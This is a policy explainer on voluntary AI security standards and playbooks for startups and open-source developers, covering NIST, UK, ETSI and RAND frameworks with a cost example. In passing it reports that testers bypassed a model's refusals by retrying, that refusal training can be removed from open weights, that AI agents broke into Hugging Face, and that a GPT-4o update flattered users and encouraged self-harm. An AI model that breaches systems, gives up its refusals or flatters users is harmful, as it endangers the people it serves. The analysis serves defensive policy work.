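# Can voluntary standards and shared playbooks help startups and open-source developers take up AI security practices?

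## Smaller AI developers and the national security risks they carry

A smaller AI developer is a startup, an academic group or an open-source project that builds, adapts or distributes AI models or AI software without the security staff of a large laboratory such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Governments, standards bodies and industry groups offer these developers voluntary help with security: technical standards, guides, free tools, warnings about attackers, and shared handling of software flaws. Whether this help works depends on what a team has that an attacker might want and what the team lacks to protect it.

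### Who the smaller developers are

A startup seldom needs to train a model from scratch. R Street Institute's *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate* explains that developers save time and computing power by refining pre-trained models from repositories such as Hugging Face for a particular task. Suppose a ten-person startup downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, run and modify. It trains the model further on old insurance letters and sells insurers a service that sorts claims. The startup now holds customer data and the keys to some rented servers, but its weights differ only slightly from a file that anyone can download for free.

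Other teams give models away. In June 2023, the Large Model Systems Organization and the University of California, Berkeley, released version 1.3 of their language model Vicuna-13B. Epoch AI, a research organization that measures AI progress, lists it as an open-weight model with restrictions on its use. An academic group that releases a model this way need not run a service, because other people run the published file themselves.

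Some of the people who matter most to AI systems don't work on models. Much internet software, including AI services, encrypts its traffic with a cryptography library called OpenSSL. *Securing the Open Frontier* (Neaher, 2025), a study for the Stimson Center, lists OpenSSL among the critical projects that just a few people run. Many maintainers (the people who review changes to a project and release new versions) work for free, but in a 2020 survey that Neaher cites, about 52% of open-source contributors were paid specifically for their open-source work.

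An organization can belong to more than one of these types. LiteLLM, for example, is an open-source gateway that programs use to send requests to many AI models. The company that develops it serves enterprise customers, but most users know it simply as a library. It is downloaded about 23 million times a week, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

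### Theft, misuse and compromised components

The RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) names theft, misuse and compromise as the harms that security standards for high-risk developers should prevent. These categories were written with the largest laboratories in mind and need some adjustment for smaller developers.

Theft and tampering target the developer's own models and systems. An intruder may copy weights the developer meant to keep private, or alter them so that the model misbehaves for its users. Ray, an open-source framework for running large AI workloads, had a flaw that let attackers steal credentials, control servers remotely and corrupt AI models. The R Street Institute reports that the flaw exposed thousands of companies in March 2024. The national security risk varies with the model. Stealing a model that is good at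 finding software flaws gives a foreign intelligence service or a criminal group a capability its developer had withheld. Tampering matters most when a government agency or a hospital acts on the model's output.

People can misuse an open-weight model without stealing it. The developer of a closed model can watch for abuse, ban users, repair safeguards and withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that developers permanently lose these options once the weights are public. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still works after release, but anyone with the weights can often undo it easily. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a task, but testers got past the refusal by repeating the attempt a few times. Open weights also let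 organizations run a model on their own machines without sending data to a provider, and some safety research depends on them.

A compromised software component harms the people who install it. On October 21, 2026, attackers published a LiteLLM release that stole cloud logins and AI service keys from machines that installed it. It drew about 49,000 downloads in under two hours, before the public index of Python software quarantined it, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*. Large firms are also exposed. Four weeks later, credential-stealing code turned up in two releases of Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents, according to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026).

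The three types of team carry these risks in very different proportions.

| Developer | Theft or tampering | Misuse of a released model | Compromised component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup adapting an open-weight model | Customer data and server keys are worth stealing; the weights usually are not | Slight, because the base model is already public | Slight as a source; real as a victim |
| Group releasing open weights | Theft matters until release; altered copies can circulate afterwards | The main risk | Some, because others build on the model file |
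| Maintainers of a widely used library | No model to steal; attackers want the power to publish a release | Slight | The main risk |

The insurance startup therefore adds almost nothing to two of the three risks, because a criminal can get the same base model without its help and nobody else installs its code. A break-in would harm the insurers and their customers, but any small firm with sensitive data faces that risk. This assessment changes if the startup sells to a defense ministry, has its own capable model that it doesn't release, or adapts a model to write working attacks on software. Otherwise, a set of controls (specific safeguards, such as a log of who has read the weights) designed for a frontier laboratory would mostly waste the ten people's time.

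### How close to the frontier a small team can get

Misuse of open-weight models is more than a minor concern for national security because these models trail the best closed ones by only months. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the gap had averaged four months since the start of the year.

Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models lag the best models by four months depends on how it defines catching up. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks. It then found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. This test is lenient, because an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of randomly resampled versions of the benchmark data. Requiring a strictly higher score raises the estimate to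 six months. The average gap was 8 index points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11, which is roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI thinks its estimate may understate the true gap, because open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks and the leading laboratories do not always release their best models.

For cyber capabilities, AISI reported a lag of 4 to 7 months behind closed models in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months in its internal tests through most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 narrow tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography, on which GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. The 7-month figure comes from simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One of them takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates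 would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and they have no active defenders.

AISI warns that it tested only cyber capabilities, so the four-month lag it found cannot be applied to other capabilities, such as biology. Anyone who quotes the figure should include this warning. The figure also does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump in cyber capability that AISI saw in April 2026 in two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. That jump helps explain why CAISI (since renamed CAISSI), the AI testing center at the US standards institute NIST, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

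Later evidence on the gap between open-weight and closed models is mixed. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a cyber version of Epoch AI's index to place the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some scores used in such comparisons rest on only a few tests. A November test by the evaluation company Vals suggests a smaller gap. In two simulated corporate break-ins, an open-weight DeepSeek model met 73% of the objectives at $2 to $3 an attempt, while a restricted OpenAI model met about 81% at $17 to $46, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which relays a story in WIRED. An estimate of four to seven months seems fair for cyber, though it depends about as much on the choice of test as on the choice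 of model.

Training such a model is far out of reach for a small team or volunteer project. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose models have led the open-weight field, are well-funded companies, and Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about 6 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The lag figures matter for smaller developers because they indicate what a small team can download, alter and pass on. Hardware is less of an obstacle than one might expect, since Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics processors match frontier performance within a year or less.

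A capable model also does not necessarily cause harm. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stands by his earlier claim that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had leaked. He had argued that GLM-5.3 reached the same level of capability and that little had visibly changed more than a month after its release. When he returned to the subject on October 30, after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, he admitted that he was nervous about the claim. His comparison is slightly imperfect because GLM-5.3 scores 160 on the cyber index that Mantell and Stewart report, while Mythos Preview scores 165. But he is right that a working exploit is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into one-click exploits, at roughly $1,000 each, but an attacker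 would still have to get people to visit the malicious page.

Defenders also use open-weight models. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 for help when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The Next Web adds that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risk reportedly covers certain closed frontier models and so far excludes open-source ones.

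### Standards, best practices, playbooks and information sharing

Neaher interviewed fourteen security and standards professionals, who often began by asking what she meant by "standards." She uses the word for any voluntary technical specification that is widely known and available, and she distinguishes two kinds that arise in very different ways.

A best practice develops informally as developers copy what works from one another until most of them do it, and it needs no formal approval. One example is keeping dependencies, the outside software a program needs to run, up to date. A voluntary consensus standard goes through a formal process at a standards body such as the International Organization for Standardization, where working groups of volunteer experts weigh a proposal's robustness, cost and ease of use before the body adopts it. Best practices sometimes become formal standards.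 One difference that small teams notice immediately is that standards bodies often charge for a license to their documents.

A playbook is narrower and more practical than a standard. It sets out who does what, and in what order, during a given security task or incident. A standard might call for a team to replace any password or key that may have leaked. The playbook specifies who revokes the key, by when, and which colleague checks that it no longer works.

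Information sharing means exchanging vulnerability reports and threat information (who is attacking, how, and what traces they leave) between developers, or between developers and government. Shared information differs from a standard mainly in how quickly it goes out of date. Advice to use two-factor login stays useful for years, but a warning that attackers are using a particular stolen account may be worthless within days.

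### Knowledge, labor, money and motive

According to LiteLLM's own analysis, as reported by The Vanguard USA, the October attack on the project began with a file containing a master key, which someone committed to a public repository on May 27, 2026. The team noticed and flagged the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. On October 10, an attacker used it to obtain a token that controlled all of LiteLLM's code. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) also traces the malicious release to the unrevoked key. The team already knew that exposed keys are dangerous, so another document explaining the risk would have taught them nothing new.

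When a team has left a security task undone, it helps to ask whether it lacked knowledge, labor, money or motive. The team may not know about the risk or the remedy. It may know what to do but not have the time. It may not have the money for an audit, a license or a separate machine for building releases. Or it may have little motive, because it would do the work while others got most of the benefit. Money only sometimes makes up for a lack of labor. A grant can pay for a contractor, but it does little for a lone maintainer who has a full-time job elsewhere and doesn't want to manage anyone.

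Each voluntary instrument supplies some of the resources a small developer needs, such as knowledge, labor and money, and uses up others. Standards and best-practice guides supply knowledge but take labor to read and carry out. A playbook also supplies knowledge, and it saves the hours a team would otherwise spend deciding who acts, though somebody still has to act. Threat information goes out of date quickly, and a team with nobody to read it gains nothing from a subscription. Tools that automatically scan code or block leaked keys replace some labor, but a person must still judge their alerts. Funding supplies money, which can sometimes pay for labor.

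Motive is the hardest thing to supply by voluntary means, because it usually has to come from a customer, a funder, a platform's rules or the team's pride in its work. Mitch and colleagues compare four ways of governing AI security and rate self-regulation with government collaboration low on both security and likely compliance, because it leaves firms to respond to market forces. They rate it well on limiting costs to firms, which matters because they also warn that overly strict requirements could shut small firms out. These ratings are judgments based on interviews and the history of regulated US industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They also concern frontier laboratories, whose paying customers can ask about security. Developers of free libraries have less of this pressure, because most of their users do not pay and many will not know they have the library installed.

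## Technical standards for securing AI systems, and what they ask of a small team

A good standard saves a small team the work of deciding which controls matter. For AI, several documents that might do this are still drafts, and the main finished one leaves much of that decision to the team.

### From research to a published standard

A voluntary consensus standard usually starts with research, because people need to know how well a control works before they standardize it. For example, limits on how much data can leave a server slow down a thief who is copying model weights, which gives defenders time to react. Mitch and colleagues find no consensus on how best to build such limits. They want pilot programs to test designs under realistic conditions, and interim guidelines for developers. Once the research is mature enough, a working group writes a draft, invites comments, revises the text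 until its members broadly agree, and passes it to the standards body for approval and publication.

A government agency can move faster than a consensus standards body because it needs comments from outsiders but not their agreement. In October 2023, President Biden ordered NIST to extend its general guide to secure software development to cover generative AI. NIST held a workshop in January 2024 and approved *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A; Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) on July 25, about nine months after the order. The document is a guideline and not a consensus standard, but the difference matters little to a team that follows it.

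NIST is now trying to speed up the consensus process with a pilot project called Zero Drafts. In *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, Dunietz, who leads NIST's AI standards group, explains that people want standards on some topics as soon as possible but also want expertise from a very wide range of participants. These demands conflict because each additional group of participants brings more comments to settle.

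Under the pilot, NIST proposes topics and asks the public which ones to prioritize. For each topic it chooses, it publishes a concept paper and then a draft, which it revises through further rounds of comment. It then submits the text to a standards body as a proposal, which the body's members can still change.

NIST put its "Zero Draft" pilot online in March 2025 and released the first full public draft in July 2026. The draft contains guidance and templates for documenting models and datasets publicly. NIST accepted comments until September 16 and plans to submit the final version to a standards body, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). The pilot's other topic is testing and evaluating AI systems. A group that releases open weights could use the documentation templates directly, but the pilot isn't developing a security standard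 on either topic.

The first public draft appeared only after sixteen months, so the pilot hasn't yet shown that it saves time. It may save time later if a standards body receives a text that most of its members can already accept. Mitch and colleagues worry that a hurried draft could leave out important perspectives and lock in a practice before anyone knows whether it is the best one. This would hurt a small firm more than a large one, because the small firm has nobody to spare for arguing with a customer who insists on the published wording.

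### Who takes part, and who pays to read the result

The main cost of joining a working group is staff time. Suppose an engineer costs a startup $100 an hour and the group needs four hours a week for two years. That comes to 416 hours, or $41,600 before travel. Even half as much would be hard for a small firm to justify, because its competitors could use the finished standard without having paid to develop it. A large laboratory can assign someone to the work and may gain a standard that matches what it already does.

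Commenting on a NIST draft might take a day. NIST accepts comments by email, runs a Slack channel for discussing its AI control overlays, and invites organizations to host listening sessions for Zero Drafts. NIST says its community of interest for AI cybersecurity has more than 6,500 members, but signing up takes little effort, so that number reflects interest more than influence on the text. Comments on Zero Drafts are put on the public record, which may deter a startup from admitting that its security is too weak to meet a requirement. For most small teams, the best use of a day is probably to find the one requirement they couldn't meet and propose an alternative.

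The price of reading a standard is a smaller barrier than the cost of helping to write it. NIST's documents are free and carry no US copyright. The European standards body ETSI also lets anyone download its standards. ISO, the international body, sells its standards, but a copy costs a startup less than a few hours of an engineer's time. ISO standards are harder for volunteer projects to use, because their contributors are spread across many countries and employers, and a project cannot paste the copyrighted text into its public repository for everyone to work from.

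### NIST's secure development profile

SP 800-218A remains the most complete of NIST's AI security documents. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that prompted it, but NIST still lists the document as final. It builds on SP 800-218, NIST's general guide for software developers. Readers need both because SP 800-218A mostly adds to the older text instead of repeating its examples.

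The profile has four groups of practices: preparing the organization, protecting code and data, producing secure software, and responding to vulnerabilities. These groups contain 48 tasks, of which Booth and colleagues give 21 high priority, 22 medium and five low. Six tasks are new, and they mostly concern things that ordinary software projects don't have, such as training data and model weights. A team should, for example, check its training data for signs of tampering, keep a record of where the data came from, and separate the weights from the data.

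Booth and colleagues write that the profile is "not a checklist to follow" and expect organizations to drop the tasks that don't apply to them. This flexibility helps a small team only if someone on the team can tell which tasks to drop. For example, they suggest considering preventing all human access to model weights, which would be pointless for a public base model. Elsewhere they do distinguish between open and closed models, recommending that developers monitor the integrity of weights for every model but their confidentiality only for closed ones. Some management tasks take little work in a small firm. Obtaining leadership's commitment to secure development, for instance, can take just a short conversation with the founder.

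Independent review is harder. The profile gives high priority to having a design's security checked by a qualified person who did not work on it. A startup with several engineers can arrange this by interrupting someone else's work, but a lone maintainer needs outside help.

The profile also has a large gap for any startup that runs a service. It covers collecting data, training, fine-tuning and building a model into other software, but not deploying and operating the finished system. Much of the insurance startup's risk lies there, in its customer data and server keys. Booth and colleagues also seldom explain how to carry out their recommendations. NIST was considering adding one-sentence implementation examples to a future version, which would save a small team more work than another set of recommendations.

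Booth and colleagues suggest that organizations sharing the work agree in writing on who handles each task. A startup that adapts an open-weight model can make such an agreement with its customers and its cloud provider. It usually can't make one with the model's developer, who released the model under a license and has no obligation to the startup.

### The overlays and the Cyber AI Profile

NIST's SP 800-53 catalog contains more than a thousand security controls and variants for federal systems. An overlay is a selection of these controls, adjusted to a particular type of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned uses: adapting generative models, adapting predictive models, running a single AI agent, running several agents together, and developing AI systems. NIST renamed the project in October 2026, after an executive order required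 agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence." Anyone searching for earlier material still needs the old name, COSAiS.

NIST has repeatedly missed its target dates for the overlays. It first aimed to publish a draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it released an annotated outline of the predictive overlay for discussion. Victoria Pillitteri, who manages NIST's security engineering group, said in May that the full draft would come in the summer, a draft of the overlay on agents by early fall, and final versions by 2027, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). At the start of December, the January outline was still the newest text on the project's page.

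A startup that adapts a language model needs the overlay for generative AI most, but NIST chose to start with predictive systems. The slides for NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Working Session* (2026) show a separate volume for developers and a series that runs into early 2027. The developer volume should connect the SP 800-53 catalog to SP 800-218A and to NIST's draft guide on misuse, but NIST (2025) said this mapping depends on resources. The finished overlays will be optional, and organizations can use as many or as few of the suggestions as they find useful.

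The Cyber AI Profile applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. It covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defense, and preparing for attacks that use AI. NIST took comments on a preliminary draft for 45 days, until January 30, 2026, and planned a fuller public draft later that year. NIST still listed the profile as a draft in August, when Megas, Patrick and Snyder (2026) published their *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1*. In mid-November, NIST's renamed project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, listed the profile's status as "Reviewing Comments."

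Small teams have little reason to wait for either document. The overlays will draw on SP 800-218A, so controls a team adopts from it now should remain useful. According to Washington Technology, Pillitteri also said the new guidance is meant to add to existing security measures, not replace them.

### The UK code, the ETSI standard and the Coalition for Secure AI

The British government published its voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. Its thirteen principles cover a system from design to disposal. Under the code, developers should train staff about threats to AI, track their models and data, secure their suppliers, document and test their systems, tell users how to use them safely, and issue security updates. They should also monitor running systems and properly dispose of data and models they no longer need. The last few principles are useful to the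 insurance startup because they apply after deployment, a period SP 800-218A does not cover.

In April 2025 ETSI published a technical specification based on the code, TS 104 223, and it has since published a European Standard, EN 304 223. The code is therefore further along in formal standardization than NIST's overlays, which still exist only in outline. But it leaves much of the detail to its readers. An engineer required to secure the supply chain, for example, must still work out which of two hundred software packages to inspect first.

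The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is a voluntary industry effort that began in 2024. Mitch and colleagues list Google, IBM, Microsoft, Intel, NVIDIA and OpenAI among its members, who develop open-source standards and best practices together. Its working groups cover software supply chains, risk governance, AI agents and preparing defenders. Small teams can read the results for free. The members have valuable knowledge of which controls work in large systems, but few have recently had to choose between completing a security task and releasing their only product update that week.

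CoSAI's papers are closer to agreed best practice than to a consensus standard. They can help a team that already knows what problem it has. A small team that runs a service should probably start with the UK code and then look up details in SP 800-218A, because the code is shorter and covers the whole life of a system.

### RAND's security levels for model weights

The documents above say little about how strong an attacker a developer should prepare for. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues address this in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which defines five security levels by the attacker that a developer could probably stop:

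- Level 1: amateurs.
- Level 2: professional hackers who look for easy targets.
- Level 3: organized cybercrime groups and malicious insiders.
- Level 4: routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies.
- Level 5: the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack weights and estimates which attackers could carry out each one, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. A developer can start with the attackers who would plausibly want its model and work out which measures it needs against them, which is more useful than asking whether it is secure in general.

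*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (May 2026), the first revision of a standard for Level 5 security in AI data centers, assumes attackers with state resources and expertise years ahead of the public state of the art. A small team could not defend against such attackers alone, and few small teams have model weights that would attract them.

The levels concern weights that a developer wants to keep secret. *Security*, a talk from the research organization FAR.AI on data centers and weights, excludes open weights at the start as "a whole other situation." Users of an open-weight model mainly need a way to check that nobody has altered their copy.

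RAND has since extended the approach to research ideas. Its *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* identifies 44 ways these ideas can leak and proposes five corresponding levels of protection. Ideas are harder to guard than weights because a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal them. This matters to a startup with a new training method but hardly affects one that follows a public fine-tuning recipe.

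### The gaps in existing standards

Mitch and colleagues checked whether developers can find standards for the measures they need to reach these levels. They compared the 126 measures that Nevo and colleagues recommend for levels 2 to 4 with five existing frameworks: SP 800-53, ISO/IEC 27002 (a general catalog of information security controls), CISA's Cybersecurity Performance Goals, the US National Security Agency's guidance on deploying AI systems, and PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard. They found that several measures had no explicit standard. They published only the most critical of these, so their list can't be used to calculate what percentage of the 126 lack one.

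The right-hand column below judges how much each gap matters to the insurance startup.

| Area | Controls without detailed standards | Importance to a startup adapting a public model |
|---|---|---|
| Weight storage | Detecting hostile inputs and outputs; monitoring every interaction with weights; new hardware protection | Input checks matter; the rest protects secrecy the base model doesn't have |
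| Model resilience | Detecting hostile outputs; reconstructing outputs | Some, if customers act on the output automatically |
| Hardware | Continually checking every device with access for signs of compromise | Useful, but basic device security comes first |
| Security tools | High-quality decoy systems; monitoring that most employees can't access | Slight |
| Testing | Repeated attempts, automated and manual, to steal the weights | Slight |
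| Company policy | Vetting investors; protecting details of the security system; ranking leak prevention above other goals; four independent layers of security | Slight, unless the firm sells to defense customers |

Most of these gaps affect developers with valuable secret weights. The insurance startup could improve its security a great deal with controls that are already standardized, so more staff time would help it more than better standards would. But a small company that trains its own capable model and keeps it private may need several of the missing controls and lack the researchers to design them.

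The comparison also omits SP 800-218A, which addresses some of the same subjects. For example, Booth and colleagues recommend limiting how fast users can query a model during development and including hostile examples in training data. Each recommendation is a sentence long, not a detailed standard. Still, with the profile included, the gaps are a little narrower than the RAND table suggests.

Mitch and colleagues single out confidential computing, which isolates data and weights even while a processor is using them. The latest AI processors offer it, but when the study appeared in 2025, nobody had deployed it at the scale needed to train frontier models. Anthropic had asked the US government for technical standards for confidential computing. If large laboratories and cloud companies work out how to deploy it at that scale, small teams may eventually be able to rent it, which would be more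 realistic than building it themselves from a standard.

### A worked example with twelve people

Suppose the insurance startup that sorts claims has grown to twelve people. It rents its servers from a large cloud provider, and nobody works on security full time. Booth and colleagues tell organizations to consider cost and feasibility but give no figures, so the hours and prices below are assumptions, including staff time at $100 an hour. Another team could easily need half or twice the time.

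The eight controls follow the tasks in SP 800-218A, with some extension to the running service.

| Control | Setup hours | Hours a month | Cash in first year | What the cloud provider supplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-factor login and minimal access rights | 16 | 1 | $720 for two security keys each | The login system; the startup sets the rights |
| Keep keys and passwords out of code, and revoke any that leak | 24 | 2 | $600 | A secure store for keys |
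| Check the origin, hash and file format of the base model | 8 | 1 | None | Usually nothing |
| Fix and scan the versions of software packages | 16 | 4 | None | Sometimes a scanner |
| Separate training from the customer service | 40 | 2 | $1,200 | Separate accounts and encrypted storage |
| Check and protect the training data | 24 | 3 | None | Storage and access logs |
| Log activity and send alerts | 24 | 6 | $2,400 | The logging tools; someone must read the alerts |
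| Plan for incidents and for returning to an older model | 16 | 1 | None | Backups and a support line |

The startup would spend 168 hours on setup and 20 hours a month after that. With a full year of upkeep, the total is 408 hours, or $40,800 in labor, plus $4,920 in cash. This is just under 2% of the firm's working time, assuming 1,800 hours per person. But one engineer will probably do most of the work, and 408 hours is nearly a quarter of an engineer's year. Labor makes up almost 90% of the cost, so a grant for security tools would cover very little of it.

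If the team can't do everything at once, it should start with controls for login, leaked keys and software packages, which together take 56 hours to set up. A key scanner also needs a named person to act on its alerts, since an unrevoked master key was behind the LiteLLM attack. A rule to wait two days before installing new versions would have protected the startup from the malicious LiteLLM release, because the Python index quarantined that release within two hours. The rule needs an exception for urgent security fixes.

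Checking the base model takes less work. An engineer downloads the file from its original publisher and compares its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, with the published one. The engineer also chooses a file format that can't run hidden code when opened. A matching hash confirms that the download is the publisher's file, but the model could still contain deliberately planted behavior, which a startup has no reliable way to detect.

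The fine-tuned weights need more protection than the base model because a model can memorize parts of its training data, and a thief might be able to extract details from old insurance letters. Booth and colleagues recommend tracking models trained on sensitive data and considering whether to limit access to people who may already see that data. The startup's concern here is customers' privacy and has little to do with national security. Complete logs of inputs help the team investigate an attack, but they also need protection because they contain a second copy of the claims letters.

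By default, the cloud provider guards the buildings, maintains the hardware and separates its customers from one another, all of which it does better than a twelve-person company could. It also supplies tools for most of the controls in the table. But it won't decide which employee should lose access to customer files or notice that an engineer has pasted a key into a public repository.

The firm can't afford some other controls. An outside penetration test, in which specialists try to break in, might cost $15,000, or about a third of the cost of everything else combined. The startup could postpone it until a large customer asks for one and agrees to a price that covers it. Staffing a security desk around the clock would take at least five people. Realistically, the startup could instead send urgent alerts to an engineer's phone and accept that a quiet break-in on a Saturday night may go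 unnoticed until morning.

Other measures are more than the startup needs. Special hardware to keep weights secret would protect only the startup's changes to a model that anyone can download, and four independent layers of weight security would cost far more than the adapted model is worth to a thief. The measures listed above should stop many opportunistic criminals, but not a determined intelligence service.

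### The AI Cyber Defense Act

Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act on October 22, 2026. The bill would direct NIST to develop two sets of voluntary standards, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. One would help developers detect and prevent distillation attacks, in which outsiders extract valuable capabilities from an advanced model. The other would cover the use of AI to defend critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals.

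NIST would have 180 days after enactment to begin working with industry on model protection and to set up an AI Cybersecurity Roundtable of AI companies and infrastructure operators. The standards for defensive AI would be due within a year of the roundtable's creation, so they could arrive about eighteen months after the bill became law. The bill sets no deadline for developing the standards on distillation, but NIST would have to publish them within a year of establishing them.

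The bill's definition of private companies that could take part is broad enough to include the insurance startup. It covers businesses that develop, train, deploy or sell AI systems, and firms that supply substantial computing power, data or technical services. It excludes foreign businesses with headquarters or parent companies in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba. A volunteer project that is not a business may fall outside the definition, even if thousands of companies depend on its code. Small firms that are eligible may still lack the time to attend meetings.

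Distillation standards would most help companies with closed models. Competitors have little reason to extract capabilities from a lightly adapted public model when they can download the original. Defensive standards might help smaller developers more, particularly those that sell software to hospitals or utilities and need to know what these customers will expect.

The bill was referred to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, the last step MeriTalk reports. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

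The Stop Rogue AI Act, a separate bill from September 2026, shows how Congress could give voluntary standards more force. It would give NIST a year after enactment to write standards for identifying AI agents and recording their actions. The standards would be voluntary for most organizations, but the bill would push federal contractors to meet them when bidding for new work, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). A startup that sells to the government would have a commercial reason to follow the standards, but the same engineer would have to read another document.

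## Guidance on preventing misuse, and its limits for open-weight models

Protecting weights from theft does not stop someone from downloading a model legitimately and using it to plan an attack. The US government's guidance on that problem is NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025). It is voluntary and covers "dual-use foundation models," which NIST defines as broadly trained models that have at least tens of billions of parameters and are good at, or could easily be modified to be good at, tasks that could seriously threaten security or public safety.

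### Two drafts and no final version

The US AI Safety Institute, the NIST center that later became CAISI, published the first draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) in July 2024 and the second in January 2025. More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented between the two drafts. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists the main changes. The institute added appendices on measuring misuse risk, on chemical and biological weapons, and on cyberattacks. It emphasized marginal risk more, meaning the risk a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. It also revised the guidelines so that developers of open models could apply them proportionately, and added advice for cloud providers, hosting sites and firms that adapt other people's models.

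Comments on the second draft closed on March 15, 2025, the last step that Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* records. NIST does not appear to have published a final version since. The draft relies partly on an executive order that President Trump revoked days after the draft was released, which may explain some of the delay.

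A team can use the draft anyway, since even a final version would be optional. Its age affects the suggested tests more than the procedures, because open-weight models have improved a great deal since January 2025.

### The seven objectives

Suppose a five-person university group takes a public model with 30 billion parameters, trains it further on chemistry papers, and plans to publish the result. NIST sets out seven objectives, and the group would do most of its work on them before release.

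Under the first objective, the group forecasts what its model will be able to do by looking at similar models already in use. It then writes threat profiles, each naming a possible attacker, the chain of tasks the attacker must complete, which of those the model could help with, and the resulting harm. For example, a lone attacker with little training might get useful help troubleshooting a chemical procedure but would still have to buy the ingredients and find somewhere to work. For each profile, the group estimates how likely and how bad the harm would be, compared with what the attacker could do without the model.

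For the second objective, planning, the group decides which safeguards each dangerous capability would require, sets aside time for them, and agrees on what to do if they are inadequate. The third is protecting the model from theft "(if necessary)," as NIST puts it, which for this group means only until it publishes the weights.

Measurement comes fourth. NIST recommends starting with automated tests that need few resources and moving to more demanding ones if the results are unclear or worrying. Testers should get the best performance they can out of the model, including by fine-tuning it, and should allow for attackers who have more time or money than they do. They should also have a red team (people acting as attackers) try to get around the safeguards.

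The fifth objective is the release decision. The group should count a safeguard only if it has evidence that the safeguard works. It then estimates the remaining risk under the kind of access it plans to give. It leaves a margin of safety because attackers will keep learning after release. If the risk is still too high, it can delay the release or limit access.

The second-to-last objective, monitoring and responding, includes watching for misuse, preparing for incidents, giving people a way to report problems, promising not to sue researchers who test the model in good faith, and paying them for flaws they find. The last objective, disclosure, includes publishing a report on the risks and tests, and sharing verified cases of misuse with other developers.

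An open-weight developer can apparently follow most of NIST's guidance, since 12 of the 20 practices fall under the first five of the seven objectives, but publishing a model's weights weakens several of the suggested safeguards. The right-hand column below gives an assessment of how much of each safeguard remains.

| Type of safeguard | What is left once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Safer training, such as filtered data or refusals | It stays in the model, but users can try to train it away |
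| Detecting and blocking misuse | It works on the developer's own service; people running a copy can remove it |
| Limiting access or withdrawing the model | Almost nothing |
| Releasing in stages | Useful until the final stage |
| Protections outside the model, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA | Unaffected |
| Stopping development | Too late for this model |

### What publication takes away

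Monitoring, account bans and recall work for a closed model because every request passes through the developer's servers and everyone uses the same copy. A person who downloads the weights runs the model on their own machine. The developer can publish a filter for harmful requests alongside the model, but the user can leave it out.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, outsiders found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

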